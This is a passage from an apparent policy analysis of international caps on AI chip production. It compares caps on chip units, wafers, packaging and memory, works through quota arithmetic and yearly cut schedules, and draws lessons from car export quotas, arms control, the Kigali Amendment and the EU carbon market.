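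How easily production can move outside the cap depends on which process generations the cap covers. Epoch's data cover TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre families, including the versions that TSMC markets as 4-nanometre. A cap limited to those families would miss the newer 2-nanometre and A16 processes, for which TSMC expects capacity to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce. It would also miss the older 7-nanometre process, which TSMC used to make the A100. A 7-nanometre die about the size of the H100's delivers roughly a third of its performance, which makes it a poor substitute for most buyers but a usable one if newer wafers were scarce. Covering every wafer that carries processor dies for AI chips, whatever the process, would close both gaps.

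Input/output dies, which handle communication with other chips and do no matrix arithmetic, raise a similar problem. In Blackwell, the input/output circuitry shares the main dies with the processing units, but Rubin has separate input/output chiplets. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* reports that TSMC makes them on a 5-nanometre process. AMD's MI300X goes further, stacking about 920 square millimetres of compute dies on about 1,460 square millimetres of supporting dies made on an older process.

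If the cap counts only wafers with compute dies, designers can move everything except the arithmetic circuits onto wafers that don't count and fill the freed space with more arithmetic circuits. Part of Rubin's 3.5-fold gain probably comes from this. Counting every logic wafer that contributes to an AI chip closes the loophole, but then a cheap wafer made on an old process counts as much as one made on the newest. A drafter could instead count only compute wafers and expect a one-time gain as designers rearrange their chips. If supporting dies added 10% to the silicon used, for example, including them would lower Rubin's performance per wafer by about 9%.

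### Why a cap on all advanced wafers would miss AI chips

Counting all advanced wafers would spare inspectors the work of identifying designs, but AI chips account for only a small share of them. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used these shares of each component:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3–5 nm) | 7.1% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | – | about 87% |
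| High-bandwidth memory, by value | about 66% | about 90% |

Epoch AI's published figures vary a little. Another of its analyses, which uses different assumptions about production delays, puts the shares at about 12% for logic and over 90% for both packaging and memory. All the estimates leave out some AI chip designers, including Huawei, Meta and Microsoft, and rely on per-chip yields and die sizes that the manufacturers have not disclosed. None of this changes the contrast between logic and the other two components.

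Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide, so the four designers' 10% is around 380,000. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together. If an agreement had frozen the worldwide total at its 2025 level, AI chip makers could still have increased their use almost tenfold by taking wafers from makers of phones, laptops and networking equipment. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that AI designers could expand their share by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new fabs. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore restrict phones and laptops long before it restricted AI chips.

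AI's share of the newest wafers rose sharply in 2026, as the main AI chip designers moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis estimates AI-related wafers at just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027. "AI-related" may include more than the accelerators in Epoch's data, so these shares are not strictly comparable with Epoch's.

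In late 2025, 3-nanometre wafers made up about 41% of Epoch's combined 3- and 5-nanometre total. If that proportion still holds, 3-nanometre AI wafers alone are about a quarter of the combined total in 2026, and would be just over a third in 2027. AI chips still made on 5-nanometre wafers raise the AI share further. In 2026, AI chip makers could then expand only three- or fourfold within a frozen total, compared with nearly tenfold a year earlier, but even three- or fourfold is too much room for the cap to limit AI.

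A cap on 3-nanometre wafers alone would come closer. Once AI chips took 86% of these wafers, taking all the rest from other customers would raise AI production by only about 16%. Before AI chips reached that share, phone makers' wafers could add substantially more. According to SemiAnalysis, redirecting a quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafer starts would allow another 700,000 Rubin chips. The cap would also stop working once designers moved to 2-nanometre wafers. A cap on wafers for AI chips avoids these problems, but it requires inspectors to identify which designs are AI chips.

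Such a cap would remove growth in the number of wafers, the larger source of recent growth. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year for performance per wafer.

### Counting packaging or memory instead

Packaging and memory look like better places for a cap, since AI chips already use nearly all of the supply of both. Inspectors could count all CoWoS wafers, the discs on which TSMC assembles packages, without examining the chip designs. Epoch estimates TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 a month at the end of 2026.

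When packages grow, a cap on CoWoS wafers loosens somewhat more slowly than a cap on logic wafers. TweakTown reports that Rubin's package is about 4 times the area a lithography machine can print at once, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell. Adjusting only for package area, performance per CoWoS wafer rises by a factor of about 2.9 from Blackwell to Rubin, instead of 3.5. For 2028, TSMC plans packages 14 times the area a machine can print at once, and each would take up far more of a wafer.

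Manufacturers can avoid a packaging cap by packaging chips in other ways. TrendForce's *2026 Global AI Packaging* predicts that EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, will become more widely used because of its advantages in package area and cost. A treaty that capped only CoWoS would not cover those packages. To cover all advanced packaging, a treaty would need a technical definition that included newer methods, such as die stacking.

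A memory cap could count gigabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the B200 has 192, and the B300 and Rubin each have 288. Dividing TPP by memory gives 198 per gigabyte for the H100, 208 for the B200, and 486 for Rubin. A cap in gigabytes would therefore have barely loosened between the H100 and the B200. With Rubin, it would have allowed more than twice as much performance as with the B200, because Nvidia raised the speed but kept the same memory as the B300. From the H100 to Rubin, performance per gigabyte grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year, more slowly than performance per logic wafer. Memory is also easy to stockpile. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US restrictions took effect.

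Designers could also respond to a memory cap by using less HBM per chip, or none. Nvidia originally designed the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for the first stage of answering a prompt, around ordinary graphics memory. Chu and colleagues explain that this stage depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, and that the cheaper memory also avoids the need for advanced packaging. SemiAnalysis puts the CPX's dense speed at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a TPP of 80,000 from a single die. That is twice the B200's TPP, yet the chip would not count toward a cap on CoWoS or HBM. Nvidia has since considered versions with HBM, partly because rising prices for ordinary memory have reduced the savings. A cap on packaging or HBM would make the original design attractive again, but its die would still count toward a cap on logic wafers.

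## Calculating what a fixed quota admits each year

A quota of one million chips admits about 15.8 billion TPP in its first year if each chip is as fast as Nvidia's H100. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 to 1.6 a year, the range estimated earlier, the quota admits 3.3 to 6.6 times as much in its fifth year. These figures assume that the limit doesn't change which chips manufacturers design and sell. Evidence from trade quotas and arms control suggests that manufacturers would respond by making each chip more powerful, so the true figures would probably be higher.

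### Yearly additions, totals and chips in service

Let N be the number of chips allowed per year, P₁ the average performance of a chip in the first year, and g the growth factor. The performance admitted in year t is:

A(t) = N × P₁ × g^(t − 1)

The exponent is t − 1 because the first year comes before any growth. With a million chips, a P₁ of 15,800 and a g of 1.6, the third year's quota admits 1,000,000 × 15,800 × 1.6² ≈ 40.4 billion TPP, or 2.56 million H100-equivalents. Adding up the first T years gives the cumulative total:

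C(T) = N × P₁ × (g^T − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

Some of those chips will have left service by year T, because they failed or because newer chips made them too expensive to run. If every chip serves for L years, counting the year of its production, the installed stock of chips made under the quota is:

S(T) = C(T) − C(T − L)

In the first L years no chips retire, so the stock equals the cumulative total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. The table below uses four years. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

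| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit cap, g = 1.35** | | | | | | |
| Admitted in the year | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.32 | 4.48 |
| Total since year 1 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 4.17 | 6.63 | 9.95 | 14.4 |
| In service | 1.00 | 2.35 | 4.17 | 6.63 | 8.95 | 12.1 |
| **Unit cap, g = 1.6** | | | | | | |
| Admitted in the year | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 6.55 | 10.5 |
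| Total since year 1 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 5.16 | 9.26 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| In service | 1.00 | 2.60 | 5.16 | 9.26 | 14.8 | 23.7 |
| **Wafer cap, g = 1.3 to 1.5** | | | | | | |
| Admitted in the year | 1.00 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.7–2.3 | 2.2–3.4 | 2.9–5.1 | 3.7–7.6 |

If chips never improved, either cap would admit five million H100-equivalents over five years. With improvement, the unit cap admits 2.0 times that total in the low case and 3.2 times in the high case. The wafer cap, set at the 28,600 wafers a year needed to make a million H100s, admits between 1.8 and 2.6 times that total.

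A unit cap has loosened faster than a wafer cap over recent product generations, even though the wafer line overlaps the low case for a unit cap. The low case assumes that chip progress slows, whereas the wafer range comes from those recent generations. Over the two generations from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, performance grew by a factor of 1.60 a year per package and 1.35 per wafer. At those rates, the fifth year of a unit cap admits about twice as much as the fifth year of a wafer cap.

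Real additions would rise in steps. If a new generation of chips, 2.5 times as fast as the last, arrives every two years starting in year 3, the quota might admit 1.0, 1.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.25 million H100-equivalents in its first five years. A review at the end of the second year would show no erosion. If the first new generation arrives in year 2 instead, the quota would admit 1.0, 2.5, 2.5, 6.25 and 6.25 million, and the five-year total would rise from 13.3 to 18.5 million. The smooth formula gives a total between the two.

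Erosion has its most lasting effect on the installed stock. Suppose chips last four years. If their performance stayed constant, the stock would reach four million H100-equivalents in year 4 and stay there, since each year's new chips would only replace those retiring. When chips improve, the number in service still levels off at four million, but their combined performance keeps growing by a factor of g every year.

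Epoch AI ignores chip retirement in its estimate of world capacity because sales grow so quickly that old chips hardly matter. They matter more under a cap, where the chips that retire in a given year have 1 ÷ g^L times the performance of the new ones, which is 30% in the low case and 15% in the high case. With uncapped growth of 3.3 times a year, the figure would be less than 1%.

A cap might also lengthen chip lives, since owners who can't easily replace old machines have a reason to keep them running. Extending the life from four years to six raises the year-6 stock by 19% in the low case, to 14.4 million, and by 11% in the high case, to 26.3 million. An error in the assumed lifetime therefore matters less than the choice of growth factor.

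The stock formula leaves out chips that companies bought before the cap. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. If the example's quota had begun then, and those chips also served for four years, the total stock would rise slightly to about 18 million by the end of year 2, because few of the older chips would have been retired. It would then fall sharply as the chips from the far larger sales of 2024 and 2025 were retired. By the end of year 4, all the older chips would be gone and the stock would be 6.6 to 9.3 million. It would pass its original level again in year 6 in the high case and in year 8 in the low case. In years 3 and 4, a government could point to a shrinking stock even though each year's additions were still growing. If the first year's chips were B200s instead of H100s, the stock would never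 fall below its original level.

### How much growth a unit cap stops

A million chips a year is a round number used to simplify the arithmetic, and it is far below actual production. Epoch AI estimates that companies sold about 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, a yearly rate of nearly 11 million. To freeze production at that level, a drafter would multiply the chip numbers by eleven and adjust for the average chip's performance at the time, but the growth factors would stay the same.

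Without a cap, computing capacity grows because companies make more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to the performance sold each quarter. When growth is steady, yearly sales and the installed stock rise at nearly the same rate, so the figure can be used for either.

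More recent growth has been slower. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100 after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In two other estimates, Epoch AI puts growth in newly installed capacity at 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, and growth in capacity at 2.6-fold in a later year. For a forecast from 2026, 2.5 is a better starting point than 3.3, because 3.3 includes the 2023 surge.

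Growth in capacity is growth in the number of chips multiplied by growth in performance per chip. If capacity grows 3.3-fold and performance per chip 1.6-fold, the number of chips must grow 3.3 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.1-fold. A unit cap stops the growth in numbers, so capacity then grows only 1.6-fold. That is 39% of the original growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally. In the low case, 25% remains. If uncapped growth is 2.5-fold instead, 51% remains with performance growing 1.6-fold and 33% in the low case.

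Actual sales support the higher shares. Epoch AI estimates that the total performance of the chips Nvidia and Google sold grew 2.84-fold a year between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. The number of chips grew 1.66-fold a year and the performance of the average chip 1.71-fold. If a unit cap had frozen the number of chips in 2023, slightly more than half of that growth would have continued. In a single quarter, though, the number of chips can account for most of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by 65% in number and doubled in total performance.

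The difference in levels is much larger, because growth compounds. The following table starts every path at one million H100-equivalents in year 1.

| Path | Yearly growth | Admitted in year 5 (millions) | Five-year total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, trend since 2022 | 3.3 | 119 | 170 |
| No cap, trend since 2024 | 2.5 | 39 | 64 |
| Unit cap, high case | 1.6 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| Unit cap, low case | 1.35 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
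| Fixed performance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

By year 5, the cap blocks between 83% and 97% of the performance that companies would otherwise have added. The uncapped rows are not forecasts. Shortages of power, memory or money could slow uncapped growth well before year 5, which would shrink the cap's effect.

A drafter can also think of the cap as a delay, since one year of uncapped growth takes two to four years under it, depending on the rates. That delay may be worth having even with no further adjustment if the agreement is meant to gain time for safety research. To hold additions at a fixed level, the quota has to fall each year by the factor by which chips improve.

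### Why manufacturers would upgrade their chips

When a cap on the number of chips is binding, permission to make one (a "slot") becomes valuable in itself. The cost of a slot adds a far larger percentage to the cost of a cheap chip than to that of an expensive one.

Epoch AI's price estimates show roughly how large this effect is. Google pays about $4,300 for a TPU v6e, which has 0.93 times the performance of an H100. Nvidia's B200 sells for about $37,000 and has 2.53 times the H100's performance. Per H100-equivalent, the TPU costs roughly $4,600 and the B200 $14,600. If each quota slot costs $20,000, the total prices rise to $24,300 and $57,000, or about $26,200 and $22,600 per H100-equivalent, making the B200 the cheaper source of computing power. The order reverses once a slot costs more than about $15,000. The comparison favors the TPU because Google pays only its supplier's price for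 a chip it designed itself, while Nvidia's price includes the chip designer's profit. Still, any fixed charge per chip would shift demand toward more powerful chips.

The cap changes chip design as well as the choice among existing models. Suppose a package costs $10,000 to make and an improvement would add $2,000. Without a cap, the improvement pays only if it raises the chip's usefulness by more than 20%. Under a cap, if the manufacturer also needs a slot worth $20,000, the full cost is $30,000. The improvement adds less than 7% to that, so many improvements that were too expensive without the cap become worth making.

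Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, derives this as a general rule for firms under a limit on numbers. In simplified notation, a firm keeps improving its product up to the point where:

f′ ÷ f = c′ ÷ (c + λ)

Here f is what a buyer gets from one unit, c is the cost of making it, f′ and c′ are the changes in f and c from a small further improvement, and λ is the value of a slot. Without a limit, λ is zero. A tighter limit raises λ and leads firms to upgrade further. The model assumes that buyers value a unit twice as good the same as two ordinary units. This assumption is rough for cars but more natural for AI chips, because two slower chips can do much of the work of one fast one.

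How governments share out the slots affects who upgrades. If manufacturers can trade slots, makers of strong chips will buy them from makers of weak ones. If each firm has a fixed share that it can't sell, a maker of weak chips stays in business but has a strong reason to make its chips bigger.

### Japanese cars under the export restraint

The best-known test of this theory comes from the car trade. On 1 May 1981, under pressure from Congress, the Japanese government announced a limit on car exports to the United States. The limit for the first year was 1.68 million cars, or about 1.83 million vehicles including utility models and exports to Puerto Rico. The trade ministry gave each manufacturer a fixed share. The limit applied to the number of cars, whatever their size or price, and imports matched it almost exactly.

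In *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, the economist Robert Feenstra (1984) collected the list prices and features of 22 Japanese models. To separate improvements in quality from increases in price, he estimated how price depended on length, weight, horsepower, fuel economy, air-conditioning and type of transmission. This method, called a hedonic regression, gives each feature an estimated price. A car's "quality" is then the price that its features predict, and any price increase they don't explain counts as a pure price rise.

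Between 1980 and 1981, the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8% and their quality by 6.0%. For small American cars, which competed with them most directly but faced no quota, price rose by 11.4% and quality by 0.7%. Feenstra estimated the effect of the restraint from the difference between the two groups. By this measure, it raised prices by 8.4 percentage points, of which 5.3, or about two-thirds, came from better cars.

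Some of the most expensive models changed the most. Toyota made the Cressida heavier and more powerful, and Datsun made air-conditioning and automatic transmission standard in the 810 Maxima. Imports of these two models grew faster than those of any other established model, even though their list prices rose by more than average.

The number of cars in Feenstra's sample fell by about 3% from 1980 to 1981, but the number multiplied by quality rose by about 3%. Imports therefore increased by the measure that matters for a limit on computing power, even though the restraint reduced their number. The restraint began only in the spring of 1981, so the 1981 figures include a few months before it.

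The 1984 study is limited because it covers a single year of change, uses list prices that miss dealer discounts, and relies on small American cars to show what would have happened without the restraint. Adding other features such as roominess and turning circle to the regression hardly changed the quality estimate. A later study, *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988), covers 1979 to 1985 and finds substantial upgrading in cars but no clear change in compact trucks, on which the United States charged a 25% tariff instead of setting a quota. This matches the theory, because a percentage tariff raises the prices of cheap and expensive models in the same proportion and so gives no reason to upgrade.

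A quality gain of 5% in a year is small next to a growth factor of 1.35, but the restraint on car imports was also mild. Feenstra's estimates of demand imply that imports in 1981 were about 11% to 18% lower than they would have been without it. A quota of one million AI chips would cut production by around nine-tenths from its 2025 rate and make each place in the quota far more valuable. Chips also differ more from one another than cars do. Switching all production to the best chip available would have raised performance by about 75% in the third quarter of 2025, without any new designs.

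The upgrading was partly wasteful for car buyers. In his 1993 paper, Feenstra estimates that the loss was between a quarter and a third of the value of the added quality, because buyers would not have paid the full cost of the extra features in a free market. A similar loss would arise with AI chips, because manufacturers would build larger packages than their customers would otherwise choose. The waste would make computing power more expensive, which might slow its growth a little, but the chips would still have the extra performance.

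### Missile launchers and warheads

Arms control offers a closer parallel to packages that hold several dies. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with an interim agreement that froze their numbers of land- and sea-based launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so inspectors did not have to enter either country. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

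The United States had already begun to deploy Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads that could hit separate targets. By 1975 it had replaced single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs in 550 of its 1,054 silos. This roughly doubled the number of warheads on its land-based missiles, from 1,054 to 2,154, without adding silos. The navy fitted most of its missile submarines with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

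The launcher limit did not cause all of this. The United States had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, partly to get past Soviet missile defences, and would probably have deployed them anyway. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the car study that a limit on numbers makes each unit more powerful, but it does show that two governments can both comply with a limit on launchers while the capability they care about multiplies. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, added limits on the number of warheads per missile.

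### Bigger packages and wafer-scale chips

Like a launcher, a chip package is easy for inspectors to count, and manufacturers can put more inside it. If manufacturers moved from the B200's two dies to four, on top of the growth in the high case, the year-5 quota would admit 13.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 6.6 million. The growth factor of 1.6 already includes the B200's second die, so a drafter should add another doubling only if the cap makes packages grow faster than they have in the past.

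There is room for such growth. The largest packages that TSMC plans for 2028 would hold about seven dies if they kept Rubin's proportions. Such a package would be harder to power and cool. Epoch AI lists the two-die B300 at 1,400 watts, so seven similar dies would need nearly 5,000 watts. But data-centre owners would pay a lot for cooling if they could not buy more packages.

The extreme case is a wafer-scale chip, which uses almost a whole wafer as one processor. The American company Cerebras already sells one. A wafer yields about 35 working H100s, so a wafer-scale chip with the same performance per wafer would equal about 35 H100s but count as one chip. A quota of one million such chips a year would admit about 35 million H100-equivalents. Making them would take a million wafers, while Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used around 380,000 in 2025, so the supply of wafers would limit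 production and the quota would have no effect.

At the B200's yields, 380,000 wafers supply about 12.5 million working dies after packaging losses. Manufacturers could use all of them within a quota of one million chips by putting only 12 or 13 in each package, for a total of about 16 million H100-equivalents.

A quota also needs to define "one chip". When Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the two dies in each package separately, according to Epoch AI. The example here counts packages, which makes the total three million chips. If an agreement limited "GPUs" without defining them, the parties could disagree about the count by a factor of two, and every manufacturer under the quota would prefer to count packages. Counting dies would remove the gain from combining ordinary dies in one package, but a wafer-scale processor would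 still count as a single die.

These changes do little to loosen a wafer cap because the total performance it allows does not depend on how manufacturers divide the silicon. For instance, the two-die and four-die versions of Rubin Ultra would have delivered nearly the same total. Under the example's cap, manufacturers that made only wafer-scale chips could start at most 28,600 a year. At the H100's performance per wafer, these would equal about one million H100-equivalents, the same as the ordinary chips they replaced.

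Manufacturers under a wafer cap would still improve whatever the cap did not count. Because each wafer would become more valuable, they would drop designs that get little performance from it, starting with old chips on mature processes. They would also move sooner to denser manufacturing processes and give more of each die to the arithmetic circuits that raise TPP. The growth factor of 1.3 to 1.5 comes from a period when AI chip wafers had no quota, so the upper end is more likely once a cap limits production.

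## Setting a fixed schedule of cuts

Drafters can stop a unit cap from loosening by writing yearly cuts into the agreement. If performance per chip grows by a factor of g each year, the quota in year t has to be:

N(t) = N(1) ÷ g^(t − 1)

The number of chips then shrinks as fast as each chip improves, and the quota admits the same total performance every year. As a share of the previous year's quota, the yearly cut is:

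cut = 1 − 1 ÷ g

This comes to 25.9% in the low case for chip progress (g = 1.35) and 37.5% in the high case (g = 1.6). The cut is always smaller than the growth it offsets. If chips become 60% faster, 37.5% fewer of them can do the same work.

The table applies both rates to the example of one million chips a year. It also includes a stricter schedule, explained below, under which admitted performance falls by 10% a year. The table again assumes that chips last four years.

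| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant additions** | | | | | | |
| Chips allowed, g = 1.35 (thousands) | 1,000 | 741 | 549 | 406 | 301 | 223 |
| Chips allowed, g = 1.6 (thousands) | 1,000 | 625 | 391 | 244 | 153 | 95 |
| In service (millions of H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Additions falling 10% a year** | | | | | | |
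| Chips allowed, g = 1.35 (thousands) | 1,000 | 667 | 444 | 296 | 198 | 132 |
| Chips allowed, g = 1.6 (thousands) | 1,000 | 563 | 316 | 178 | 100 | 56 |
| In service (millions of H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The agreement has to define each percentage as a cut from the previous year's quota. If the parties read "37.5% a year" as a share of the first year's quota, they would cut the quota by 375,000 chips every year and reach zero in year 4.

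The same formula works for a wafer cap. If performance per wafer grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, the annual cut is 23% to 33%. At the central value of 1.4, the example cap of 28,600 wafers would fall to about 5,300 in year 6.

### Holding or shrinking the installed stock

Constant additions don't immediately produce a constant stock. In the example, it levels off only in year 4.

Keeping the stock level is harder when an agreement starts near actual production, because most chips in service are young. Suppose the performance added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually, roughly the trend since 2024. The chips that retire in the agreement's first year would together have only 6.4% of the performance added the year before. To keep the stock exactly level, the parties would have to cut the number of chips produced by 95% to 96% in that first year, then raise the quota as larger generations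 retire.

A smoother plan sets yearly additions at a quarter of the existing stock, since chips last four years. The first cut in the number of chips is then 70% in the low case and 75% in the high case, followed by the ordinary yearly cuts. The stock still rises by 37% over three years, but it returns to its starting level in the fourth year and stays there.

To shrink the stock by a steady percentage, the yearly cut has to be larger throughout. If the parties want the stock to change by a factor of h each year, the cut is 1 − h ÷ g. For a 10% yearly reduction, h is 0.9 and the cut is 33% in the low case and 44% in the high case. In the table, the stock starts to fall only after year 4.

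### The cost of a wrong forecast

A fixed schedule depends on a forecast of g, and errors in that forecast compound. Each year, the performance the quota admits is multiplied by the true growth factor divided by the assumed one. If drafters assume 1.35 and the true factor is 1.6, admitted performance rises by 18.5% a year (1.6 ÷ 1.35 = 1.185) and reaches 2.3 times the target after five cuts. If they assume 1.6 and the true factor is 1.35, it falls to 43% of the target after five cuts.

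| | Admitted in year 6 | Six-year total | In service in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (millions of H100-equivalents) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Planned for 1.35, actual 1.6 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Planned for 1.6, actual 1.35 | 0.43 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| No cuts, actual 1.6 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 23.7 |

Even the lax schedule prevents most of the erosion that an unchanged quota would allow. Drafters who can't decide between the two cases could use the geometric mean of 1.35 and 1.6, about 1.47, which gives a yearly cut of 32%. The year 6 result would then be between 65% and 153% of the target.

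Cuts that are too deep are easier to correct than cuts that are too shallow, because the parties can issue extra quota, whereas chips made under a lax schedule stay in service for years. An agreement meant mainly to restrain computing power should therefore lean towards the higher growth factor. A tighter quota also gives manufacturers more reason to build bigger packages, which is another reason to choose the higher factor. Lower sales might leave manufacturers less money for research, but scarce chips would also sell at higher prices, so it would be unwise to count on chips improving more slowly.

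### Yearly cuts or cuts at product launches

Chips improve in jumps, so yearly cuts don't add the same amount of performance each year, even when the forecast is right on average. If chips improve 2.5-fold every two years and the limit falls by 37.5% a year, the performance allowed each year swings between about 0.6 and 1.0 million H100-equivalents when the first new chip launches in year 3. If it launches in year 2, the range is 0.95 to 1.6 million.

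The parties could instead wait for each launch and then cut the quota by 60%, which would offset a 2.5-fold gain in performance per chip. But most chips sold in the first months after a launch would still be the old model, so the quota would allow only about 40% of the target performance. Manufacturers launch at different times, so the parties would also have to agree whose launch counted. A company could delay the cut by delaying its new chip or by releasing it as a minor update.

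Yearly cuts avoid these arguments, and smaller quarterly cuts would make each date matter less. Four quarterly cuts of 7.2% have the same effect as one yearly cut of 25.9%, and four of 11.1% have the same effect as one of 37.5%.

### Saving quota and stockpiling chips

Most quota systems let companies carry unused allowances into later years, a practice called banking. Banking helps a manufacturer whose new product is late. In the European Union's emissions trading system (EU ETS), which caps greenhouse gases and lets companies trade permits, a one-tonne permit saved for five years still covers one tonne.

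A saved chip slot allows more computing power the longer it is held, because chips improve. If manufacturers bank 100,000 slots in year 1 and use them in year 6, those slots allow 1.05 million H100-equivalents in the high case, which is more than the target for the entire year. To prevent this, the agreement can divide the number of saved slots by g for each year they are carried forward, which would reduce the 100,000 slots to about 9,500. A simpler rule would let unused slots expire after a year.

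Even without this problem, the EU found that it needed a way to take surplus permits off the market, and it uses a reserve to do this. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants to halve the reserve's intake rate, from 24% to 12%. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups that campaigns for a tighter cap, warns in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) that this would lead to chronic oversupply.

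The most damaging stockpiling would happen before the first quota takes effect. At the sales rate of late 2025, each quarter between the announcement and the first quota would add 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four years of production at the example's target. The parties could prevent a rush by counting chips from the day of the announcement and deducting any excess from later quotas.

The baseline can cause a similar rush. The Kigali Amendment is a 2016 agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), it bases developing countries' limits partly on their average production and consumption in 2020–2022 or, for some, 2024–2026. Countries adopted the agreement before any of those years, so a developing country could earn a higher limit by using more of the gases. To avoid this, a chip agreement should base its limits on past years.

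Once a production quota binds, buyers can't hoard more chips than it allows, but manufacturers can still hoard loose dies and memory stacks, which a unit cap doesn't count. A country with a large stock of these parts could assemble chips quickly if it left the agreement, so inspectors should record them too.

### Review dates

Reviews limit how long a bad forecast can go uncorrected. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for a general review every three years. If the parties had planned for chip performance to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and the true factor was 1.6, the quota would admit 66% more than the target by year 4, after three cuts. To return to the target in year 5, they would have to cut the number of chips by 62%, instead of the 37.5% a year that a correct forecast would have required. The extra 1.25 million H100-equivalents from the first four years would still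 be in service.

More frequent reviews would reveal the drift sooner, but with yearly reviews the parties could mistake a launch, or a quiet year before one, for a change in the trend. A sensible compromise is to publish the sales-weighted average every year and revise the cut every two or three years, comparing quarters at the same stage of the product cycle. The agreement can also fix the formula in advance, so that the parties only have the data to argue about.

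### The phase-down of refrigerant gases

The Kigali Amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. According to UNEP's summary, most developing countries had to stop increasing their production and consumption in 2024. They must then reach 10% below their baseline in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 and 80% in 2045. A second group of ten countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, starts in 2028 and must reach 85% below baseline in 2047. Developed countries started in 2019 and must reach 85% by 2036.

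UNEP projects that the phase-down will prevent emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, but the steepest cuts for developing countries are still many years away.

The limits also use carbon dioxide equivalents, as the industry overview *Kigali Amendment* notes, so a gas that warms the climate more uses up more of a country's allowance. A tonne in this unit means the same in 2045 as in 2024, so negotiators could leave five years between steps. A fixed number of chips, however, provides more performance as chips improve. If a unit cap had followed the main developing-country timetable, with a freeze in 2024 and a 10% cut in 2029, it would allow 4.0 to 9.4 times as much performance in 2029 as at the start. A schedule written in chips needs far larger cuts, at least once a year.

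### The European emissions cap

The EU lowers its emissions cap each year by a percentage called the linear reduction factor. The percentage applies to a fixed earlier quantity of permits, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until legislators change the factor. The factor was 1.74% from 2013 to 2020 and later rose to 2.2%. According to Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, legislators decided in 2023 to raise it to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028, and to make one-off cuts of 90 million permits in 2024 and 27 million in 2026.

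In July 2026, the Commission proposed to slow the cuts to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040. One reason, Mondaq's *EU ETS Review* reports, was the Commission's view that the current factor would take the cap to zero around 2040, faster than the EU's climate target for that year requires. The Commission also faced political pressure. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites rising energy prices and damage to industrial competitiveness. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) names Italy and Poland among the system's critics, while Spain warned that weakening it would punish companies that had invested early in cutting emissions.

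The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the member states. The cap has kept falling in the meantime, and the Commission says emissions in the covered sectors have dropped by more than half since 2005, though the cap is only one of the causes. Governments tightened this schedule in 2023 and may loosen it only a few years later. The drafters of a chip agreement should expect the same pressure to loosen its schedule, and decide in advance who can change the cuts and which rate applies while the parties disagree.

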